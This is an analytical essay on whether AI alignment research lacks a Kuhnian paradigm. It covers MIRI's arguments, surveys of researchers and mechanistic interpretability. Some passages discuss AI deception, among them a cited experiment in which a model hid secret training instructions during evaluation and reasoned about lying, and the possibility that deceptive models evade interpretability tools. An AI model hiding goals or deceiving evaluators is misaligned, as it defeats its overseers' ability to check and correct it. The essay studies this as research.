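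Physicists can now answer this. For a cannonball to circle just above the ground, gravity must bend its path as fast as the ground curves away. This requires v²/R = g, where v is the cannonball's speed, R is the Earth's radius and g is the acceleration due to gravity. So v = √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres per second, and the cannon should point horizontally. No cannon can put a ball into such an orbit, but the same laws govern the path of a spacecraft. MIRI hoped that its simplified problems would be useful in the same way.

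In 2018 MIRI published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky that expands the analogy. Alfonso thinks future pilots can keep the Moon in view and steer. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, tells him that "everyone is confused about rocket trajectories". She reasons that anyone who knew how to land on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it. She also admits that the problem may not matter, because it is hard to know in advance which questions are important.

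The dialogue is persuasive largely because readers know that Beth is right about rockets. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, said in a discussion of the dialogue that it was meant only to make the view clear, not to argue that alignment resembles the rocket case. It describes one way the world could be, and people then have to look for evidence that the world is that way. So neither the dialogue nor the earlier essay supports the claim that alignment researchers are confused.

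The story can also easily be told differently. One reader sided with the spaceplane designers and suggested that they could fit a curve to the data from their first flights, which might be accurate enough without a theory of gravity. Bensinger doubted that basic research worked that way. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newtonian mechanics would help, but points out that reaching the Moon also required solving many other problems, several of them at least as hard. Another critic compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers working on the safety of the Saturn V from what they knew about fire arrows. A defender answered that MIRI was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity. Each comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how far existing methods are from the ones people will need.

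### Can people solve a problem they could not have solved in principle?

The first step of the argument must be true in one sense, because a program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. Anyone with a practical solution therefore has an unbounded solution too. But people can still dispute what counts as being able to say how to solve a problem.

Developers taught neural networks to recognise cats by training them on labelled photographs, without anyone writing down what makes a picture a picture of a cat. From 2012, such networks recognised objects much better than earlier programs did. Developers also taught language models to follow instructions by training them on people's judgments of their answers, without a formula for a helpful answer. They could describe the training, but not the program it would produce.

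On Soares's view, image recognition is no counterexample, because people already knew how to do it in principle. He divided open problems in AI into those that people could solve by brute force and those that they could not, and put vision in the first group. If an indestructible box displayed a picture and questions about it, and scored the answers, an unlimited computer could test every hypothesis about the box up to some length. It could then give the answers that the surviving hypotheses predict will score well. In a footnote, Soares described deep learning as a tool for making such problems practical to solve.

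The answer works, but it weakens the link between brute force and understanding. The brute-force recipe for vision needs only a score that the machine cannot tamper with, not an account of what seeing is. So people can pass Yudkowsky's test for a problem they barely understand, and when they fail it, they may lack only a reliable score. That may well be the situation in alignment, since a capable system could mislead the people who rate it. If so, researchers could look for a reliable score by experiment as well as by theory.

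In the comments on his essay, Soares argued that more fundamental tools were missing. He gave the example of expert systems, which AI developers built in the 1970s to reason from large collections of hand-written rules. Those developers might have concluded that messy rules were the best anyone could do. Judea Pearl and others then worked out the theory of probabilistic graphical models, which show how uncertain facts bear on one another, and the theory replaced a whole class of improvised methods. Jacob Cannell, a commenter who favoured neural networks, disputed this history. He said graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were the first method to replace them almost everywhere.

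Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how their AI modeled the world at several levels. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the method, and wondered whether Cannell thought they would instead call it "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". So far the evidence has favored Cannell's side. Language models can discuss a diamond as a gemstone, as a lattice of carbon atoms or in terms of quantum mechanics, and nobody designed the structure that connects these descriptions. But Soares had asked for a system that would reliably pursue diamond, and a model's ability to describe diamond does not show that it would reliably pursue it.

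Even when researchers find an unbounded solution, they may learn little from it. *Unbounded analysis* describes two ways this can happen, one of which is to simplify away the confusing part. For example, MIRI wanted to know how an agent could build a successor that kept its goals. If an agent can simulate its successor exactly, it can check what the successor will do. But it must then be larger than its successor, so each new agent has to be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky therefore required that the agent approve its successor without knowing exactly what it will do. People worked on this problem entirely on paper for about nine years.

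The other way is to hide the confusing part in a symbol. Someone might take a formula for maximising reward and add a term for all the effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware, without saying how to calculate it. The formula then looks complete but is not a program. In both cases, Yudkowsky's warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. The test is sensible, but it relies on the researcher's own sense of what the confusing part was, and Yudkowsky concedes that mistakes are more likely to survive when nobody can run the code.

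One of his reasons for accepting these risks has also weakened. He wrote that current AI systems were often poorly suited to demonstrating the problems he expected in advanced ones. A reader has since noted on the page that "current" meant a decade ago, and that nobody can confidently make that claim about today's systems.

### Can a field have a paradigm while its concepts are confused?

Even if alignment researchers are confused about goals, agency and how an AI's model relates to the world, that doesn't show that they have no paradigm. The best counterexample is Newtonian physics, which is at the centre of MIRI's analogy. Leibniz and Huygens objected to the idea of gravity acting across empty space, and Newton declined to say what caused it. Calculus had no rigorous basis until the nineteenth century, and in 1734 George Berkeley ridiculed mathematicians for using quantities that were neither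 zero nor anything else. Yet physicists already had model solutions, agreed problems and a common way to check answers, and they used them to work out the motions of the planets and eventually the moon.

If all researchers in the field recognised the diamond problem as open and agreed on what would solve it, the field would be closer to having a paradigm, however confused they were. We can't tell whether they agree from facts about solutions that use unlimited computing power.

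Confusion matters more when it prevents people from judging each other's work. Soares wrote that researchers without a formal understanding of a problem may not be able to tell when they are making progress. In the dialogue, Beth complains that when she points out a flaw in someone's design, they just reply that their rocket won't do that, and the design is too vague for anyone to prove them wrong. If proposals for aligning AI are similarly vague, the field lacks agreed standards of success, which is a good reason to call it preparadigmatic. But that is a claim about how researchers evaluate proposals, which people can check by seeing whether different groups accept the same results. It may be true of only some kinds of alignment work.

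### Should foundational work come first?

Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved this. In an earlier draft of his page, he conceded that being confused about a problem did not necessarily mean that whiteboards were the best way to make progress on it. In the current version, he says only that it is sometimes worthwhile to work on a confusion in its simplest setting, and he allows that writing real programs can help too. For example, Poe might have discovered search by trying to build a machine that recognised legal moves.

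In the same draft, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would want an unbounded analysis of how to steer a car, because engineers already had working programs for self-driving cars and were not confused about the task. Similarly, the closer someone thinks existing algorithms are to supporting a safe AI, the less reason they will see for very basic work. People who accept the whole argument about confusion can therefore still disagree about what to do next, because they expect different things from present methods.

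Soares added a historical argument. Turing and Church worked out a theory of computation before computers existed, Shannon did something similar for chess, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory a formal foundation after centuries of paradoxes. These are all successes, however, and in the rocket essay Soares acknowledged that early theorists might equally have spent their time on the aether. Probability is also a doubtful example of foundations coming first. Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933, by which time astronomers and insurers had been using probability for well over a century. (MIRI later became pessimistic about its own foundational research.)

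MIRI denies that trained systems make the whole argument obsolete. It sees success without understanding as the danger, because a method that works on today's systems may fail on more capable ones. Soares illustrated this in 2015 with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the capacitors that human designers rely on. It met the goal, but would have failed in a room without that computer. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed this solution.

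The more recent version is in MIRI's *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025. It describes modern AI systems as "grown" rather than designed, and says training shapes what they do without reliably giving them particular goals. It adds that "an AI can behave in docile ways when convenient, without actually being docile." MIRI compares training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI also expects that many of the problems with superintelligent systems will not appear in weaker ones, so developers will have to solve them on the first critical try.

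This argument is stronger than the one from unbounded solutions because it depends on how well trained behaviour carries over to more capable systems, about which researchers have some evidence, rather than on whether anyone can write an ideal program. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret during evaluation and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie. The experiment supports MIRI's claim that good behaviour can be misleading, and shows that researchers can reproduce at least one such problem in a model much weaker than the ones MIRI fears. However, MIRI warns that people may dismiss early examples because the systems are still bad at deception.

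The reply also doesn't establish that foundational work should come first. Interpretability could provide understanding too, though MIRI doubts that it would be enough. In *The Problem*, MIRI expects that people could in principle build AI without these defects, but regards this as a long-term hope that isn't realistic for systems in the near future. It mainly recommends that governments intervene to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

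## Does disagreement among researchers show that alignment has no paradigm?

Disagreement shows that a field has no paradigm only if researchers disagree about what its problems are or what would count as solving them. Alignment researchers do disagree about both, but much of the evidence people cite is disagreement about other questions, such as when advanced AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, or which projects to fund.

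Researchers can share a paradigm and still disagree deeply, as the nineteenth-century dispute over atoms showed. They can also disagree about forecasts, such as how likely a city is to have a large earthquake in the next thirty years, and about priorities, such as whether to build another particle collider. In each case, both sides can still use each other's results.

Of the five tests, disagreement bears mainly on whether researchers share problems, share standards, and build on other groups' results. Disputes over forecasts and priorities are not by themselves evidence that alignment has no paradigm. But a dispute over a forecast can become a dispute over standards if the two sides can't agree on what evidence would settle it, and this happens often in alignment.

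### Do alignment researchers build on each other's work?

In 2023, Soares argued on LessWrong that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. He had noticed that whenever someone arrived with the skill and drive to lead research, they started in a new direction. Christiano's work did not speed up Yudkowsky's, and Wentworth's did not speed up either of them. A leader might find one or two like-minded collaborators and, with good support staff, work perhaps twice as fast. But Soares had tried and failed to get several leaders to work in the same direction.

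Soares explained this by saying that there are very many possible approaches and few people have an intuition that can guide them through any of them, so each new leader will probably pursue a different one. He thought this was a healthy way for a field to start, but he worried that extra people would save little time. If every approach needed thirty years of work, starting more of them would not bring the solution any sooner. If some approaches are shorter than others, extra people help a little. For example, if each approach is equally likely to take 20, 30 or 40 years, a single approach takes 30 years on average, and the quickest of four takes about 22. If four researchers could instead share the work on one 30-year approach equally, they would finish in seven and a half years.

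But researchers can build on each other's results without stacking. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years working mostly alone on Fermat's Last Theorem, and three more mathematicians might not have made him much faster. He still relied on decades of other people's results, and other mathematicians checked his proof and found a gap, which he repaired with a former student. Soares's own comparisons also weaken the link between failing to stack and lacking a paradigm. He mentioned Napoleon, who never found other generals like himself, and Steve Jobs, who never found a worthy successor. If outstanding leaders are hard to combine in war and business too, their failure to combine in alignment is weak evidence about the field's foundations. It would be stronger evidence if none of these researchers could use the others' finished work.

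One commenter accepted Soares's examples but thought they came from the least paradigmatic part of the field. Several groups were working on interpretability and on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check), and both areas had grown substantially in a couple of years. The commenter knew that Soares valued these areas less. So people who disagree about which alignment research is important will also disagree about whether the field's contributions build on one another.

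The commenter also suspected that some people work alone for avoidable reasons. An agenda that attracts nobody after many years may be unproductive, and people in Soares's circle may have been too keen to invent their own strategy rather than join someone else's. The commenter expected more of them to converge as AI systems improved and the risks became easier to see.

Another commenter agreed with Soares and thought the problem would last. The commenter argued that in new fields, the founders' ideas attract young researchers who at first only add details, and that a younger generation often takes 20 or 30 years to develop serious criticisms. The commenter thought that a demanding field usually needs 30 to 40 years to reach normal science, and that alignment, then perhaps 10 to 15 years old, would need at least another 25 to 35. But subtracting alignment's age from 30 to 40 years leaves 15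 to 30, and the commenter named no fields that had followed this schedule. The study of electricity roughly fits it, but the study of light took about two thousand years.

### What do researchers agree about?

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes the disagreements in more detail, based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. McLean chose interviewees for their range of opinions and backgrounds, their seniority and how easy they were to reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from MIRI, the group most associated with the claim that the field is confused. The counts are minimums, because not every topic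 came up in every interview.

McLean concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might think. Seven people expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Seven believed to some degree that a misaligned AI might take over, and two explicitly disagreed. Interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments.

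Most of these disagreements are about forecasts and priorities, but at least two are more fundamental. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, wanted AI systems to be able to work out a society's rules by observing it, as most people do when they recognize that an old sign telling them to wear a mask may no longer apply outside a hospital. She distinguished this ability from obedience, and feared that people would stop trusting banks and courts if AI systems that lacked it became part of those institutions. A researcher who accepted her view would be solving a different problem from one who wanted to stop an AI system from seizing power.

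The other is about how to tell whether a model is deceptive. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought that only interpretability could rule out deception completely. Developers don't know whether a given change in training makes deception more or less likely. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted more work on black-box evaluations, which test how a model behaves without looking inside it. She thought these could provide "up to 85% of what we need", whereas interpretability might need breakthroughs that there was no time for. Both want the same thing but disagree about standards, so if a model passed every behavioural test, Cotra could count this as substantial progress while Hubinger still considered the main question open.

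A larger survey found more agreement about priorities. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through LessWrong. As a group, they were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, less excited about getting AI systems to solve alignment, and least excited about theoretical work. They also predicted this ranking accurately when asked what other researchers thought, which suggests that each school knows something about the others' work.

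The same researchers largely agreed about what to do next, but they generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. In written answers, some complained about a lack of consensus on strategy and a lack of objective measures of research impact. The second complaint is about standards, but it is hard to know how common it was, because Berg and colleagues used a language model to summarise the answers and then picked out what they considered the main points. They work for AE Studio, a company that wants to pursue neglected approaches to alignment. Most of the respondents were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been involved in the field for two years or more.

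For a newer survey, *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security from a list of 105, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated how much solving each area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether about $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. The five areas where ratings varied least all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection. Respondents disagreed more about how to implement safety mechanisms and about several foundational areas, especially about how much progress the money would buy.

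This suggests that researchers agree more in some parts of the field than in others, which fits Kuhn's view that a paradigm belongs to a fairly small group. The evidence is thin, though, because each area had only about five ratings and people rated areas they knew, probably including their own. People can also agree that evaluations are worth funding without agreeing on how to do them. Evaluation methodology was one of the areas with the strongest consensus, and some respondents suggested that it borrow methods from experimental psychology, such as checking that a test measures what its designers think it measures. The respondents agreed that the field needs better standards, and the suggestion to borrow such basic ones implies that it doesn't yet have them.

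Some disagreement is partly about words. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* reports on polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. The group put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, then put those and one more to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes. The readers were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Both sides can be right, because those who agreed tended to mean that the issue gets too little attention given the moral stakes, while those who disagreed tended to compare the community's attention to it with most people's.

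Another statement was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Eighty-four per cent of the readers agreed, while the panel was almost evenly split. This is a forecast, but it affects standards of evidence, because someone who agrees with it has less reason to believe a model is safe when interpretability tools find nothing wrong. CaML acknowledges that the panel was probably more interested in animals and extreme suffering than most alignment researchers, so neither group is a good sample of the field.

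Broad surveys of AI experts mostly show how alignment researchers differ from other experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 9 per cent of whom were safety researchers, and found two opposed groups of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw future AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. Respondents also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 1.57 and 3.27 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks.

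An average as low as 1.29 means that nearly all the safety researchers rejected the statement. The dispute on this question is mostly between them and other people, so it doesn't show that they lack a paradigm. Their agreement isn't evidence of a paradigm either. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and there may have been only seven (all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh). They could also easily share a view of the danger without sharing a method for dealing with it.

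### The divide between safety and ethics

Co-authorship provides another kind of evidence. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which is mainly concerned with present harms such as biased decisions. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. They then classified each paper and author as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped which authors had written papers together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

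The separation is real, but some of the figures make it look larger than it is. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two communities. Roytburg and Miller interpret this as a fragile connection that depends on a few people. But when they randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration arises because a few authors have many collaborators. Chains of at most five steps connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, which is clearer evidence of separation. But 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers did not belong wholly to either side.

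Even a complete separation would not show that the field lacked a paradigm. Cosmologists and solid-state physicists seldom write papers together, but both use quantum mechanics. People can also work closely together while disagreeing about foundations. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, not a lack of intellectual exchange. They suggest that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. If so, the divide is poor evidence about paradigms.

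Roytburg and Miller's description of the two communities is more relevant than the network. Safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, and they look for failures by attacking a model. Ethics researchers blame social systems that reproduce old inequalities, and they audit models for bias. Roytburg and Miller consider the two communities' standards almost entirely separate, though they did not measure this. If they are right, safety and ethics together have no common paradigm. But each could have its own, and much ethics research falls outside alignment as alignment researchers usually define it.

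### Will the disagreements resolve themselves?

The 2022 forum post that proposed conferences on the foundations of alignment also explained why disputes in the field might last. In most sciences, when two theories predict different results, researchers can run an experiment to test them. So they tend to abandon bad theories in the course of ordinary work, without having to examine their foundations deliberately.

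Alignment researchers often disagree about systems that nobody has built. Someone might claim, for instance, that interpretability will stop working once a system is more capable than people. In 2022 no one could test this directly, and there may be no safe opportunity to test it later if the first attempt has to succeed. Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn from weaker systems. Views range from thinking that methods that work on weaker systems will also work on more capable ones, which would make alignment an ordinary science, to thinking that success on weaker systems is no evidence about more capable ones. Most researchers are somewhere in between, but an optimist could still believe that an experiment had solved the problem while a pessimist thought it had made little progress.

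This is the best argument that disagreement among researchers shows alignment has no paradigm. It starts from a forecast, but people's forecasts determine which results they accept, so one group may not accept another's solution. It also explains why more experiments might not lead researchers like Hubinger and Cotra to agree.

The argument is weaker for some questions than for others. One commenter pointed out that AI systems slightly less capable than people are probably not very different from those slightly more capable, so evidence should become more useful as AI approaches human ability. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2022, and researchers can now test some claims they could only argue about then. Such tests are less useful for understanding systems far more capable than people, which MIRI fears most. The post also conceded that researchers might find it easier to agree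 once they had a finished method to examine, even before anyone used it.

The post called for researchers to agree on whether an agenda, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning a very capable system. They could still work on different things and disagree about which agenda was the most promising. This is close to Kuhn's test of shared standards. Berg and colleagues, and O'Brien and colleagues, instead asked which areas were promising, important or tractable. To find out how divided the field is over standards, someone could describe a specific result, such as a model passing a particular test for deception, to researchers from different groups and ask each what it would establish.

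## Does the claim use Kuhn's idea correctly?

The claim uses Kuhn's idea correctly if it means only that the main groups in alignment have no solved problem in common, since that is Kuhn's own criterion for a preparadigmatic field. But people on the alignment forums often mean something else by "preparadigmatic", or draw advice from it that Kuhn's history of science doesn't support. Critics have objected to their reading of Kuhn, to their reliance on him at all, and to the assumption that no paradigm exists yet.

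### How does a paradigm win?

In a short LessWrong post, an alignment researcher argued that people had misunderstood what ends a preparadigmatic period. The researcher quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by being more successful than their competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners consider acute. On this reading, a school wins by solving problems that its rivals already thought were important. The researcher was objecting to Wentworth's advice that people in such a field spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, meaning the concepts and assumptions they bring to the problem. In the researcher's view, a field gets a paradigm from impressive results, which show that somebody's frame is at least partly right, and not from explaining frames until everyone agrees on some average of them.

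The advice was to talk to other researchers mainly to learn which problems they think are important, and then to work on those problems with one's own frame. The researcher suggested looking for problems that people in five clusters would recognise, and named one person from each as an example: Soares, Hendrycks, Christiano, Jan Leike (who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic) and David Bau (who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Northeastern University).

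Kuhn's history mostly supports this. Optical writers before Newton spent centuries answering rival schools without producing a paradigm. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of his book, Kuhn describes how Franklin's theory of electricity survived a dispute about its basic picture. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids rather than one, and electricians disagreed about this for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, and both sides kept using what Franklin had achieved. More generally, Kuhn thought that scientists need to agree that someone like Newton or Einstein has solved a group of problems, but can disagree about what makes the solution a lasting one.

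The Leyden jar fits the advice less well. In 1740 no school could have listed it as an important problem, because nobody had invented it yet. The fluid theorists arrived at it by following their own theory. If they had asked their rivals what to work on, the rivals would probably have suggested attraction.

The researcher later added that people should first develop their frames by solving some problems with them. This qualification allows a school to spend time on problems that only its own members care about. Some explaining is also unavoidable, because Bau could not choose a problem that Soares considers important, or know what Soares would accept as a solution, without understanding much of how Soares sees the subject. Finally, the advice assumes that there is at least one problem on which a result would impress all five clusters, and if there isn't, nobody can follow it yet.

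### Is alignment more like the Apollo programme?

The same researcher later questioned whether Kuhn was much use to alignment at all. adamShimi (2024), in *My Number 1 Epistemology Book Recommendation*, had urged LessWrong readers to read *Inventing Temperature*, Hasok Chang's history of how people learned to measure heat. In the comments, the researcher wrote that the community had overrated the idea of preparadigmatic science compared with case studies of complex engineering, such as the Apollo programme. Asked why, the researcher gave five reasons:

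1. Not everyone accepts Kuhn's ideas, and they have no clear empirical support beyond the case studies in his book. A study that defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to test them on data since the 1960s could change the researcher's mind.
2. Words like "preparadigmatic" often cause misunderstandings on the forums.
3. Kuhn mostly wrote about sciences that aim at discovery, whereas AI safety has to produce a particular artefact, a superintelligence that is good for humanity. Physicists without shared frames can disagree completely about what progress is. In AI safety people agree much more about ends, and are confused about means.
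4. Physicists often find a concept, such as temperature, that makes the world follow simple laws. Theories of AI agents will probably look more like biology. Researchers will understand roughly what is going on, and be able to talk to one another, long before they know the mechanisms well enough to get the properties they want.
5. Until recently there were no artificial agents to study, so nobody had the tools to develop testable theories of agency or alignment. AI systems are now capable enough for interpretability to have got started, so Kuhn applies better there than to alignment as a whole.

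The doubts about Kuhn's evidence and vocabulary are fair, but they count mainly against forecasts, such as the claim that a paradigm will arrive in a few decades. Observing that two groups reject each other's results doesn't require a theory of how sciences develop.

The comparison with biology is weaker, because a paradigm doesn't need elegant equations. Kuhn lists Lyell's *Geology* among the books that once defined a field's problems and methods, and he thought the study of heredity had recently acquired a paradigm too. If the researcher is right, though, people waiting for a paradigm should expect most of the work to remain once they have one.

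The lack of agents to study is less of a problem now than it was in 2024. The researcher had expected Kuhn's frame to become more useful as people learned to measure agency, misalignment and control. But the frame may never suit agent foundations well. In *Empirical vs Mathematical Joints of Nature*, Alex and Elizabeth plan to study how a paradigm formed in chaos theory, partly because both fields are more like mathematics than science. They are unsure what it would mean for such a field to have a paradigm. If a paradigm is just a set of methods that people agree solve problems, then areas of mathematics can have one.

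The point about producing an artefact is the most important, and Kuhn gives it some support. He noted that scientists, unlike engineers and many doctors, don't have to work on a problem just because it is urgent, whether or not they have the tools to solve it. He thought this partly explained why scientists solve problems so quickly. Most alignment researchers chose their problem because it was urgent, so they have a reason to be wary of paradigms as well as to want one. Kuhn warned that a paradigm can insulate a community from socially important problems that its members can't state in their own terms. Alignment research could mature around the problems its methods handle well and leave the original danger unaddressed.

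But alignment researchers agree about ends much less precisely than Apollo's engineers did. In 1961 President Kennedy asked them to land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth before the decade was out, and in July 1969 anyone could see that they had done it. There is no comparable test for whether an AI system is good for humanity. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits Nora Ammann, in a series of LessWrong posts from 2023, with examining what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress, and it proposes rules such as registering experiments in advance. Researchers would hardly need to ask these questions if they agreed on what success looked like.

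Apollo's engineers also knew the principles. For example, they had to decide whether to land the whole spacecraft on the Moon or leave most of it in lunar orbit and send down a small lander. The rocket equation, Δv = u·ln(m₀/m₁), gives the change in a rocket's speed, Δv, from the speed of its exhaust, u, and its mass before and after it burns its fuel, m₀ and m₁. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a Δv of about 4 kilometres per second, and the lander's exhaust would leave at about 3 kilometres per second. So m₀/m₁ is e^(4/3), or about 3.8, and every kilogram that went down and came back up needed nearly 3 kilograms of fuel. This was a strong argument for the small lander, which NASA chose in 1962, seven years before anyone landed.

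The comparison with Apollo is much weaker if researchers don't know the principles. Apollo's managers could split the spacecraft into parts, give each contractor a specification, and expect the parts to work together, because they could work out from physics what each part had to do. Researchers can't write such specifications for alignment if they don't know which properties make a system safe.

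Engineers can succeed without a theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of their efficiency in 1824. But when an engine failed or even exploded, its builders could learn from the failure and build a better one. MIRI fears that nobody will get a second try with superintelligence. Apollo is a good model for people who know the principles, and the steam engine is a good model for people who can fail and try again, but MIRI thinks alignment researchers are in neither position.

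Chang's history suggests how people might get from one position to the other. As adamShimi tells it, the first thermometer makers wanted to calibrate their instruments using something that always happens at the same temperature, such as water boiling, but they couldn't check that it did without a thermometer. Water also turned out to boil in several stages, at different temperatures. They started with imperfect standards anyway and used the results to improve them. Researchers might improve measures of deception or misalignment in the same way. But adamShimi warns that the thermometer makers relied on regularities in classical physics that are missing from most human endeavours.

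### Does part of the field already have a paradigm?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out in detail what computations a trained neural network carries out. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), people often describe the field as pre-paradigmatic. Sharkey (2025), who works in it, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that it never has been.

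He thinks it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, the mathematical study of how brains process information, and from connectionism, an older tradition that modelled thinking with simple artificial networks. Its basic concepts and methods came from these fields. The concepts include the ideas that networks represent things and that one representation can be spread over many neurons. Researchers look for the inputs that make an artificial neuron respond most strongly, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959. They also switch off parts of a network to see what changes, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning parts of a brain. The standards for what counts as a contribution are also similar. Neuroscientists could make one in 2005 by finding a neuron that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers could make one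 in 2021 by finding an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks had any structure a person could understand, so it was enough to find some and document it. The trouble was that many neurons responded to several unrelated things. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features, a, b and c, as directions 120 degrees apart:

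a = (1, 0), b = (−½, √3/2), c = (−½, −√3/2)

The first neuron is involved in all three. When only a is present, the activations (the neurons' outputs) match a's direction with a score of 1 and the other two with a score of −½, so the network can identify the feature. When a and b are both present, each scores only ½. The scheme therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

In the second wave, from 2022, researchers tried to undo superposition with sparse dictionary learning, a method that Sharkey helped to introduce. They train a second network to write the activations x as a sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ, where each d is a direction that should stand for one feature, and most of the f's are zero for any given input. This produced many features that people could interpret, but Sharkey lists several anomalies that it has not resolved:

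- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, which Sharkey suspects is behind many of the other problems.
- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and it is unclear how to find them or tell where one ends.
- Features have a geometry, with some lying in particular relations to others, and the theory doesn't explain why.
- A small dictionary misses features, while a larger one splits a feature into narrower ones. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that the general one fails to respond when it should.
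- Researchers have proposed ways to handle representations that span several layers of a network, but these are incompatible with one another or leave the other anomalies alone.
- Attempts to use the features for practical tasks have had mixed results.

By 2025 Sharkey thought a crisis had begun. The podcast host Wiblin, summarising an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, similarly said the most common version of the method was the field's biggest bet and had not lived up to initial expectations.

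"Crisis" is a better description than "preparadigmatic" if researchers know which shared assumptions are in trouble, and they seem to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a joint list of problems by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and many other organisations. Its contributors, who include David Bau, may not all give each problem the same weight, but writers on optics before Newton could hardly have produced such a list. Another of Kuhn's signs of a crisis is that scientists turn to philosophy, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* appeared in the same month as Sharkey's essay.

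Sharkey's own proposal is also a response to the list of anomalies. His team tries to split a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into components that add up to the original network. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove that component without affecting answers that don't use the fact. Sharkey says this could resolve the anomalies in theory, but that the methods are not yet robust enough to show it in practice. Adam Shai, a commenter, thought the proposal sounded much like the existing approach applied to parameters instead of activations. Sharkey replied that he had not called it a new paradigm.

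Sharkey makes a good case that interpretability researchers share methods and problems, but a weaker one that they inherited a paradigm and so have always had one. Other commenters on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* pointed out that many of the ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were hardly separate. Switching something off to see what happens is also a basic method in almost every experimental science. One commenter asked why Sharkey had left out earlier research on explaining machine-learning models, which had discussed many of the same difficulties. Sharkey concedes that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic is subjective. He says mechanistic interpretability could very well be pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning, because its researchers are still trying to get agreement there on facts, concepts and practices.

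### Does "preparadigmatic" just mean that the paradigm is bad?

The commenter TsviBT asked Sharkey what word people should use instead to mean that there is no remotely satisfactory paradigm for "the parts of the field-to-be that really matter". One answer was to say that interpretability lacks good paradigms, as Tan (2024) had argued a year earlier in *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*. Tan scored several candidates out of five for support, generality and open-endedness. The best was a mathematical description of transformers, the networks behind most language models, with 4.5 for support and 5 for each of the others. But he thought it worked at too low a level, like a complete account of an organism's chemistry when the question is whether the organism has goals.

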